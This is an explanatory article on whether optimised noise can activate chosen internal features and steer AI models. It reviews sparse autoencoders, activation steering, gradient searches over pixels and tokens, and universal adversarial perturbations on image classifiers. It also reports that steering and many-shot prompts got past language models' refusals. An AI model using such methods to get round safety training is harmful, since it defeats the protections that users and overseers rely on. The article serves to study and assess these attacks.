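# Using optimised noise to activate internal features and steer AI models

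## Features, noise and what an attacker would have to achieve

A neural network computes long lists of intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output, such as a label or a reply. Some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts that people recognise, such as a dog, a bridge or a mistake in a piece of code. Usually the inputs that produce a pattern are the ones a person would expect, but an image of coloured static or a string of gibberish can produce it too. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) found a wide variety of meaningful concepts inside models given only noise as input.

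Could an attacker search for noise that makes a model represent a chosen concept or behave in a chosen way? Noise would suit an attacker because a person looking at it would see nothing objectionable. Answering the question requires defining some terms, partly because claims that sound alike, such as "the model can be steered" and "noise fooled the model", often describe quite different achievements.

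### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current chatbots, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position carries a vector of activations. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

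In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, so whatever an input introduces early on stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A feature is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more active the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a second condition, that turning the feature up or down should change what the model does about the concept. The survey treats the idea that concepts are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes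 well. Individual neurons are worse candidates for features because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. This may be because networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

Researchers have to find the directions, and a standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

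$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards both a small reconstruction error and a small sum of the $f_i$.

Suppose a toy network has two activations and a dictionary of three features: "bridge" with direction (1, 0), "fog" with direction (0, 1), and "San Francisco" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let $b$ be (0.5, 0.5), and suppose some input produces $x$ = (5.5, 4.5). Subtracting $b$ leaves (5, 4). This can be built from 5 units of "bridge" and 4 of "fog", a total of 9, or from 2 units of "bridge" and 5 of "San Francisco", a total of 7, since (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4). Both are exact, but the second has the lower total and so the smaller penalty. The SAE would therefore assign activations of 2 to "bridge", 5 to "San Francisco" and 0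 to "fog".

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. SAE readings are approximate for other reasons too. Training the same SAE from a different random start can produce substantially different features, and a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a narrower one covers some of the same cases. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on the word "short".

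### Steering from the inside and from the outside

Activation steering means changing a model's behaviour by writing a feature directly into its activations while it runs. The simplest version adds $\lambda v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $\lambda$ is the strength. Templeton and colleagues instead fixed SAE features at chosen values. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that several studies have found that a single fixed strength steers too weakly on some inputs and too strongly on others.

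All of this needs access to the running model. An attacker using a commercial chatbot has the same access as any other user, a text box and perhaps an upload button. This usually leaves only input steering, which changes the model's behaviour through its input alone.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that even if adding a vector to a model's activations switches off its refusals, it does not follow that some prompt would do the same. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so only finitely many prompts exist, and each produces one set of activations. The space of possible activations is continuous, so almost none of it corresponds to any prompt, and the probability that steering moves an activation exactly onto that of another prompt is zero. The proof covers random vectors and the more common kind that researchers compute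 by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. A vector built to match another prompt's activation at one token will almost surely fail to match it at the next.

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, token by token. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the nearest real tokens instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered reply.

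The theorem covers only exact matches, and an attacker doesn't need one. An input might work if it brings the activations close enough to the steered ones, or if it produces the same behaviour by a different internal route. Whether a close match is enough is an open question, but a different route can work. In the same study, prompts filled with many example exchanges got past one model's refusals while moving the activations further from the steered ones. Conversely, one 8-billion-parameter model with extra safety training complied with 91% of harmful requests under steering and with none under a simple text-only attack. A steering result therefore describes a direct threat where attackers can run the model themselves, such as when a developer publishes the weights. For a model behind an interface, it is at most a hint about what to look for, and an attacker would still have to find an input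 that works.

### Random noise, optimised noise and how the search works

Random noise, such as static, shuffled pixels or tokens in arbitrary order, comes from chance. Optimised noise looks just as meaningless to people, but it comes from a search towards a stated goal.

That search usually relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of sensitivities: for each number in the input, it gives how fast some target quantity would rise if that number rose slightly. The target might be the score for a class, the probability of a particular reply, or the activity $f_i$ of one feature. With images the procedure is short. Start from static or a photograph, compute the gradient, nudge every pixel in whichever direction raises the target, and repeat:

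$$p \leftarrow p + \eta \, \nabla_p f_i(p)$$

where $p$ is the image and $\eta$ a small step size. Each nudge can be too small to see and the total effect still large, because an image contains many thousands of numbers and the search makes all of them push the same way. An attacker who wants a photograph to go on looking like itself adds a limit on the total change.

Text is harder to optimise because nothing lies halfway between one token and another, so a prompt can't be changed by a tiny amount. The usual workaround, described in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), is to compute a gradient over the choice of token at each position, which estimates how much swapping in each token in the vocabulary would help. This estimate can be badly wrong because it extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete swap, so the search uses it only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on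 the shortlisted prompts, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Searches of this kind easily get stuck, and Cardoso and colleagues found that prompts optimised in parallel from different starting points often ended with drastically different scores. In January 2024, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reported that nobody had yet successfully optimised inputs for the internal features of language models, although this had long been routine for vision models, and presented a method for doing so.

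The early work was on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and found one that was hard to see for every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On a small network for handwritten digits, optimised changes with an average size of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 100%; random noise of the same size left it at about 2%, the same as on clean images. A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary search, which mutates images at random and keeps the highest scorers, and within 50 generations a digit classifier was labelling static as digits with 99.99%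 confidence. A larger network, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, was harder to fool with noise: after 20,000 generations, pixel-level noise had reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes, and the median confidence was about 22%. Regular patterns of stripes and repeated shapes reached a median of 88%, and gradient ascent on pixels also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

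### What the attacker can see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers by what they know. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. An attacker with only query access can send inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate gradients by trying small changes. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can still trace the boundary between two labels. Against classifiers, recent methods of this sort typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A third option is transfer, in which the attacker optimises the attack on a model they hold, then tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found early on that images optimised against one digit-recognition network fooled a second network, trained on entirely different examples,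 only 5.9% of the time, but 43% of the time when they enlarged the distortion to 0.1.

White-box access in this sense is weaker than the access that activation steering needs. Someone who downloads published weights can compute gradients on a private copy, but can influence a company's deployment of the same model only through its inputs.

Access to the weights matters even more when an attack targets one chosen feature. A model's output doesn't normally show feature activity, so an attacker can't observe it through queries. Cardoso and colleagues also rule out searching on a stand-in model, because an SAE's features are specific to the model it was trained on. An attacker without the weights can only hope that noise found elsewhere has the same visible effect.

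Real attackers may not use optimised noise. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

### Four outcomes

When a paper reports that noise "worked", it may mean any of four things:

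- A feature became active.
- The output changed, meaning that it differs from what the clean input would have produced. This is disruption.
- The chosen concept appeared in the output. This is targeted injection, which also covers the case where the attacker chose an exact piece of text.
- The chosen behaviour followed.

An invented example shows how an attacker can activate a feature without getting the result they want. A holiday-rental website uses a model to caption photographs and then categorise each listing. An owner far inland wants a listing filed under "seaside", so they add optimised noise, aimed at the model's "lighthouse" feature, to a photograph of the kitchen. On the first attempt, the feature goes from 0 to a high value, but the caption still reads "a kitchen with a white table". The owner allows more noise, and the caption becomes "a blurred room with striped walls". The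 output has changed, but it doesn't mention a lighthouse. A third version produces "a kitchen with a picture of a lighthouse on the wall". The caption now includes the concept, but the model still files the listing under "countryside", because a picture on a wall is little evidence of where a house is.

The first outcome does not automatically lead to the second. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on many kinds of programming error, but noted that this alone did not show that the feature affected behaviour. To show that, they needed a separate steering experiment, in which forcing the feature on made the model produce an error message for code that had no bug.

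Many features would fail such a test. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models (open-weight language models from Google) on how closely they track particular words in the input and on how strongly they promote their associated words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the first half of the layers mostly detected input, and those in the last third mostly drove output. One feature that responded to the word "primary" scored 0.82 on input and almost zero on output, and when Arad and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model kept repeating "school". A "hair" feature in a later layer scored low on input and high on output, and at a suitable strength it made the model produce fluent sentences about hair.

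These experiments intervened on one feature at a time, but noise in the input will disturb many features besides the target, so the scores don't establish what an optimised input would do. They do suggest that an attacker who chooses a target feature by looking at which inputs activate it will often choose one that has little effect on the output.

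## Pure noise and scrambled inputs activate meaningful features

An attacker optimises noise to improve on the effects of random noise, so those effects are the baseline. Suresh and colleagues measured them in three sets of experiments. They fed static to an image model, gave models scrambled photographs and text, and looked for links between a chatbot's internal features and the false statements in its summaries. They concluded that models activate more features as their inputs become less structured, a tendency they call "conceptual wandering", and that this creates an attack surface.

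### Features found in static

The first experiment used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its image encoder is a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. CLIP can also classify an image by picking, from a list of labels, the one whose embedding (the vector it computes for a piece of text) is closest to the image's vector.

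Suresh and colleagues made 1.3 million images of Gaussian noise by drawing every pixel value independently from a bell curve. They ran the images through CLIP, which had learned from 1.4 billion captioned images, and recorded the activations. They then trained a separate SAE for each of the 12 layers, using only these activations. Each SAE had a dictionary of 49,152 features to describe activation vectors of 768 numbers.

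A dictionary learned this way has no labels, so to supply them the researchers ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through CLIP and encoded the activations with the noise-trained SAEs. For each feature in a random sample, they collected the 16 photographs that activated it most. They turned the photographs' labels into text embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity between these embeddings, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. A feature counted as interpretable if this average, its "semantic purity", was at least 0.75.

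The features in the first few layers mostly tracked position and texture. One responded to repetitive patterns like those of a dishcloth. By layer 6 there were features for furry dogs and for cheeseburgers, by layer 9 for snow and for bookshelves, and at layer 12 for jack-o'-lanterns, elephants and the faces of several cat breeds.

A second test measured whether a feature affected the output. The researchers took 32 neutral photographs that didn't activate the feature, added its direction to the residual stream at a range of strengths, and checked which label CLIP then ranked first. A feature counted as steerable only if all 32 photographs flipped to the label that was most common among the feature's top photographs.

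The paper plots the pass rates for each layer but gives no percentages in the text. It describes "a very large portion" of the noise-derived features as interpretable and "a non-negligible number" as steerable, particularly in the early and middle layers. Suresh and colleagues consider both counts too low, because a feature for something outside ImageNet's labels can't pass.

A low rate of steerable features would not be unique to noise. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which shares authors with the noise study, reports that, by a different test, typically 10–15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers are steerable. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues found that most SAE features in vision-language models were hard to interpret, hard to steer with, or both. They also found that an SAE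 trained on ImageNet photographs lacked 27–45% of the ImageNet-related concepts they looked for.

To check that the features did not depend on one training run, Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs from different starting points. Features found by both sets made up 35% of all distinct features in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. If each SAE had found 100 features, 35% would mean about 52 shared features and 14% about 25. They interpret the dip as a sign that CLIP's middle layers represent many possible concepts, which later layers narrow to a more stable set.

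Incomplete training could also produce low overlap. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on arithmetic, an SAE's reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while its features' reproducibility kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A stable reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features have settled. Suresh and colleagues also used different training settings at different layers, with learning rates ranging from 0.0001 to 0.01, which makes the layers harder to compare.

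### Would arbitrary features pass the same tests?

An "elephant" feature found this way is a direction along which CLIP's activations vary when it processes static. It is called "elephant" because photographs of elephants activate it more than other photographs do. The purity score doesn't measure how strongly static activates the feature compared with a photograph of an elephant, so this result doesn't show that CLIP detects elephants in static.

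The features' apparent meaning may also come mostly from the photographs. A trained CLIP gives similar activations to photographs of similar things, so even for an arbitrary direction, the 16 photographs with the highest activations might be related. This is an inference, but two studies of language models show that features with no learned meaning can easily look interpretable.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had really activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, though the gap was wider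 for the smallest models. The random copies had learned nothing, and their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. Features from the trained models became more abstract in later layers, but the score didn't measure abstractness.

Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model Gaussian noise in place of its token embeddings, and the scores fell to near chance. This is compatible with the CLIP result because the two experiments label features differently. Heap and colleagues tried to explain features by the tokens present during the noise runs, but those tokens had no consistent connection to the activations. For CLIP, Suresh and colleagues took their labels from real photographs afterwards.

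*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction could move only slightly from a random starting point. The paper calculates that this left a feature almost no chance of reaching the direction of any given concept. On a Gemma 2 model, SAEs with random parts scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones, on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The paper points out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

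They ran a smaller comparison on CLIP, using the same architecture as the noise study. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 corresponded to clearer concepts than random ones did, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Layers 5 and 7 are close to where Suresh and colleagues locate the wandering.

Neither critique shows that SAEs find nothing real. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming this, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods. Their fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on the editing test, across several models and layers. The scores may be too imprecise to reveal larger differences. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a standard set of SAE metrics and found two unfit for use and the others noisier than expected.

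Given these critiques, high purity alone is weak evidence in the noise study. Steerability is a harder test, because changing CLIP's predictions for 32 photographs to a single label requires a direction that affects its output. But pushing along an arbitrary direction might also move photographs towards whatever lies in that direction. Running random directions through both tests would show how often this happens, but Suresh and colleagues describe no such control. There also appears to be no independent replication yet.

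### Scrambled photographs and text

In the second set of experiments, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs in the usual way, on activations from ordinary photographs and text. They then cut photographs into square tiles or text into chunks of one to 30 words, shuffled the pieces, and counted how many features were active.

In CLIP, shuffling the smallest tiles, 28 pixels wide, raised the average number of active features at layer 6 by about 4%, from 966 to 1,004. No other layer gained more than eight features. The effect was much larger in Pythia-160m, a small language model, where shuffling single words more than doubled the number at layer 9, from about 68 to 149. The table gives the averages for some of Pythia-160m's 12 layers.

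| Layer | Normal text | 30-word chunks | 6-word chunks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Finer shuffling generally activated more features, though early layers barely responded. Suresh and colleagues thought one might expect a model to find fewer concepts in disordered input. They argue that the middle layers impose structure that the input no longer has.

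The image counts are hard to interpret as numbers of concepts. The average of 966 active features exceeds the 768 numbers in the vector they describe, and 768 directions are enough to describe any such vector exactly. The number of active features also affects which features an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in a toy model with two truly active features on average, SAEs blended separate features when their own average was held below two, and the blending worsened as that average fell.

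Some of the extra features may be responses to new edges that shuffling could have added to the photograph. CLIP divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide, while the tiles were 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide, so every cut fell inside a patch and could create an edge there.

Another possible explanation is that the activations were unlike those the SAE was trained on. The SAE may need more features to reconstruct an unfamiliar activation than a familiar one, even if the model itself represents no more concepts.

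The toy dictionary of "bridge" (1, 0), "fog" (0, 1) and "San Francisco" (0.6, 0.8) shows how. Suppose a familiar input gives (3, 4) after the offset is subtracted. Five units of "San Francisco" describe it exactly, so one feature is active. Now suppose a scrambled input gives (4, 3), which has the same length but a slightly different direction. The exact description with the smallest total activation is 3.75 units of "San Francisco" plus 1.75 of "bridge". Two features are now active instead of one, only because the dictionary has no entry for the new direction.

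This explanation is an inference, and how much of the measured rise it accounts for is unknown. It fits the pattern across layers. Shuffling leaves the words unchanged, so early activations, which depend mostly on individual words, should remain familiar. Later activations depend more on context, which shuffling destroys. But the same pattern would appear if the model really were searching for meaning in its middle layers.

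Measuring how accurately the SAEs reconstruct scrambled activations would help distinguish between the explanations. If accuracy dropped sharply, the extra features would look more like a result of the SAEs fitting those activations poorly. The reconstruction scores that Suresh and colleagues tabulate, 99% of variance explained for images and 70–92% for text, are for natural inputs. Training an SAE on scrambled text would also show whether the feature count remained high.

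The number of active features also depends on the SAE's design. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, so even disordered input couldn't raise the count above that limit. The paper also concerns features that switch off when someone paraphrases a text. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context to a prompt changes which features are active more than local edits do. A change in SAE readings therefore doesn't by itself show that the input is meaningless.

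Suresh and colleagues used only the number of active features at layer 6 to predict which natural photographs CLIP would mislabel. Their predictions scored 64.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For shuffled photographs the score was 61.3. This weak link between the count and CLIP's errors doesn't show why the count rises, since an unusual photograph could be hard both for the SAE to represent and for CLIP to label.

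### Features that predict false statements

In the third set of experiments, Suresh and colleagues used ordinary articles instead of noise. They had Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, summarise 1,006 articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (full of unsupported claims).

They then tried to predict the scores from Gemma's features as it read the articles, by fitting a linear model to each feature's highest activation in the article. On held-out articles, features at layer 11 accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.271). They also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy. Features at layer 18, the last layer tested, did no better than chance at predicting the scores.

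Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On a set of trivia questions, the method scored 70.8 at spotting wrong answers, compared with 68.9 for the best alternative and 50 for chance. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it scored 53.9, while a method based on lexical similarity scored 66.4.

To test whether the features contributed to the false statements, the researchers set the ten most predictive of the 16,384 features at layer 11 to zero. For the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one case, Gemma had written that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023, a date that wasn't in the article. With the ten features suppressed, it left the date out.

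Part of that fall may be regression to the mean. The 252 summaries were the worst of the set, so almost any disturbance that made Gemma write new ones might have improved the average. Suppressing ten random features would show how large this effect is, but Suresh and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

Even if the ten features do cause false statements, the experiment doesn't connect them to noise. CLIP received the static, Pythia received the shuffled text, and Gemma wrote the summaries from intact articles. No experiment tested whether a noisy input activates extra features that then cause the same model to make a false statement.

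### What an attacker could take from this

Suresh and colleagues write in their abstract of "opening the attack surface for potential adversarial attacks". They are more cautious in their impact statement, where they say they present no immediately actionable recipe for controlling models. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, a summary from Mila, the Quebec AI institute where several of them work, suggests that the method could instead help against "hijacking attempts", but reports no test of this.

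The experiments show features becoming active, as far as the SAE readings can be trusted. They also show disruption, since CLIP mislabelled shuffled photographs more often than intact ones. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) gives an example of disruption in a model that writes captions. When noise was added to a picture of a camera lens, the model's visual features changed and it described "a colorful, patterned object, possibly a piece of art", a wrong answer that nobody had chosen in advance.

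Suresh and colleagues made a chosen concept appear in CLIP's output only by editing the model's activations. In the steering test, they flipped the labels of ordinary photographs by adding a direction to the activations. They did not look for an image that produces the same effect, which an outside attacker would need.

Their results might still help an attacker decide where to look. Some of the directions along which static varies can also change CLIP's label when pushed far enough. But the researchers chose the strength by search and describe the resulting activation as "artificially high", while static may move CLIP only slightly along the same direction. If so, static would activate the feature without affecting the label. In language models, interference between unrelated features might offer another route. *Signal in the Noise* reports that interventions on prompts, as well as on features,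 shifted the next-token predictions of two small models.

Suresh and colleagues also leave open whether these findings hold for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest model they used, Gemma 2B-IT, has about two billion.

A simple, direct test on CLIP would be to pick, from the 1.3 million images of static, the one that most activates the "elephant" feature and check whether CLIP labels it an elephant. This would probably rarely work, because even the evolutionary search by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, which had a target at every step, seldom produced pixel noise that an ImageNet classifier labelled with high confidence.

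## One perturbation that misleads an image classifier on most images

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker can compute once and add to photographs they have never seen. It changes the label that an ordinary classifier gives to most of them. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013, by contrast, took a separate search for every photograph. Because a classifier outputs a single label, it is easy to measure how much more often an optimised pattern changes the label than a random one does.

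### How the search works

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea. Let $k(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to an image $x$. They looked for a single vector $v$, with one number for each number in the image, such that

$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation. The second requires that it change the label of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of natural images. In one version of the experiment, $\xi$ was 10, so no pixel value could change by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see.

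The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would give the image, with $v$ already added, a different label, and adds that change to $v$. Whenever $v$ exceeds the size limit, the algorithm reduces it to fit. It repeats this process over the whole set until $v$ changes enough of the labels. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to succeed, because a change that works for one image could undo the effect on another.

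Using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten for each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a perturbation for each of six networks and tested it on 50,000 other photographs. The share of labels that changed, called the fooling rate, ranged from 78% for VGG-19 to 94% for VGG-F. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

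The perturbations also worked on networks they were not computed for. The one for VGG-19 changed between 54% and 74% of labels on the other five networks, and the least successful pairing of networks still gave 39%. An attacker without a network's weights could therefore change many of its labels, but would not choose the new ones, because the algorithm is not designed to produce any particular label. Most of the altered photographs still received one of a few "dominant" labels, perhaps because these labels cover large regions of the space of possible images.

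On a network called CaffeNet, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same size changed 10%. For most photographs, random noise would have to be about ten times larger to change the label.

To explain why the optimised perturbation worked so much better than random noise, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that would give each photograph a different label. Many of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, no single vector could have done much better than a random one. A random vector built from the 100 most important shared directions changed 38% of labels, roughly four times as many as random noise drawn from all of the more than 100,000 directions. Optimising within those 100 directions more than doubled the effect again.

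### Patterns between random and optimised noise

If a small set of directions can have so much effect, an attacker might find useful patterns without any access to the network. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tried procedural noise because it resembles universal perturbations. Computer-graphics artists use the formulas that generate this noise to draw natural-looking textures. The paper tested two kinds, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, each with four adjustable parameters that control properties such as the width of the bands.

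They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with random parameters, allowed pixel values to change by up to 16, and added every pattern to 5,000 photographs. For comparison, they used 10,000 patterns of random noise in which every pixel value changed by exactly 16, up or down. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the network Inception v3 misclassified.

| Type of noise | Weakest pattern | Median pattern | Strongest pattern |
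|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Gabor | 24.7 | 49.1 | 61.8 |
| Perlin | 26.4 | 57.7 | 73.2 |

These figures include photographs that the network gets wrong anyway, which make up 22.3% of the set. Random noise therefore added about 5 percentage points of error, and the median Perlin pattern about 35. (The fooling rates above count every change of label instead, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.)

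Optimisation added little here, because a random pattern with the right kind of structure can cause most of the errors that an optimised one would. When Co and colleagues tuned the Perlin parameters on 50 photographs by querying the network, the resulting pattern produced a 71% error rate on the test set, about the same as the best 2% of random draws. The strongest random Perlin pattern also worked on other networks, with error rates of 87% on VGG-19 and 77% on ResNet-50.

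Co and colleagues suggest that these textures strongly activate low-level features, since the first layers of image networks learn filters that look much like Gabor patterns. The evidence for this is mostly visual resemblance.

Procedural noise gives an attacker little control over the new label. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label covered no more than 10% of the photographs. Some patterns were exceptions, such as the strongest Gabor pattern, which made the classifier label 38% of the photographs it affected as "window screen". Even then, an attacker can only get labels that happen to suit the texture, and getting an arbitrary label requires optimisation.

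### Whether the photograph or the perturbation controls the output

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied perturbations optimised towards a chosen label. They asked whether the photograph or the perturbation determines what the network computes when it receives both.

Just before its final step, an ImageNet classifier has a score, called a logit, for each of its 1,000 classes. Usually only the highest matters. Zhang and colleagues compared the complete lists of scores for the photograph alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together, using the Pearson correlation:

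$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (c_i - \bar c)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the scores for class $i$ in the two lists, and $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the lists' averages. The result is 1 if the lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Take an invented classifier with four classes:

| Class | Photograph alone | Perturbation alone | Both together |
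|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sea lion | −2 | 6 | 5 |
| Bus | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Every column averages zero, so the formula needs only products and squares. For the photograph and the combination, the products are 4, −4, −10 and 16, which add up to 6. Dividing by $\sqrt{40 \times 46}$, or about 43, gives a correlation of 0.14. For the perturbation and the combination, the products add up to 50, and the correlation is 0.99. The network responds to the combined image almost as it does to the perturbation alone, although a person would see a slightly grainy cat.

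To check the measure, the researchers added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation identified which one 96% of the time. In the other 555 the sum got a third label, and the two correlations were closer together. When one input dominates, then, the measure is a good guide to which one it is.

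They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The classifier's scores for the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with its scores for the clean one. Its scores for the noise alone had little influence on the result.

A universal perturbation optimised for the label "sea lion" reversed this. The scores for the combined image followed those for the perturbation and had close to zero correlation with those for the photograph. The perturbation was also the smaller of the two signals. None of its pixel changes could exceed 10 out of 255, while a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to about 25. The researchers concluded that universal perturbations are features and that "images behave like noise to them".

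When a perturbation was made for a single photograph, the combined image's scores still followed the photograph's, even though the top label had changed. They had little correlation with the perturbation's own scores, so such a perturbation seems to work only in combination with its photograph. Universal perturbations optimised without a target also dominated the photograph, but less strongly than the "sea lion" one.

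If photographs are only a noisy background, it shouldn't matter which ones the search uses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the ImageNet photographs with unrelated collections of everyday objects and scenes. For GoogLeNet, averaged over eight target labels, the chosen label appeared on 59.8% of test photographs when the search used one of these collections and 59.9% when it used ImageNet. With the unrelated photographs, the "sea lion" perturbation succeeded on 50% of test photographs for AlexNet, 62% for GoogLeNet, 70% for ResNet-152, 76% for VGG-19 and 83% for VGG-16. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also found that the choice of photographs barely mattered.

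Photographs can replace other photographs as backgrounds, but plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well. "Noise" therefore only loosely describes the photograph's role. Perhaps a perturbation has to be optimised against real edges and textures to overpower them.

These attacks achieve targeted injection, at least in the simple form a classifier allows, where the attacker's chosen concept is the label. But they needed white-box access. When Zhang and colleagues tested the "sea lion" perturbations on networks other than the ones they were made for, the label changed on 35–83% of photographs but became "sea lion" on fewer than 2%. The only exceptions were transfers between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, where the label became "sea lion" on 45% of photographs in one direction and 14% in the other.

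Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, looked for the same kind of dominance without choosing a label. Their search rewarded a pattern only for making the network's scores the same with and without a photograph underneath. For VGG-19, it found a regular texture that the network classified as "common iguana" with confidence that rounds to 100%. When the texture was added to test photographs, the network gave 93% of them that label. For VGG-16, the label was "sock", or "church" when the search used a different collection of photographs.

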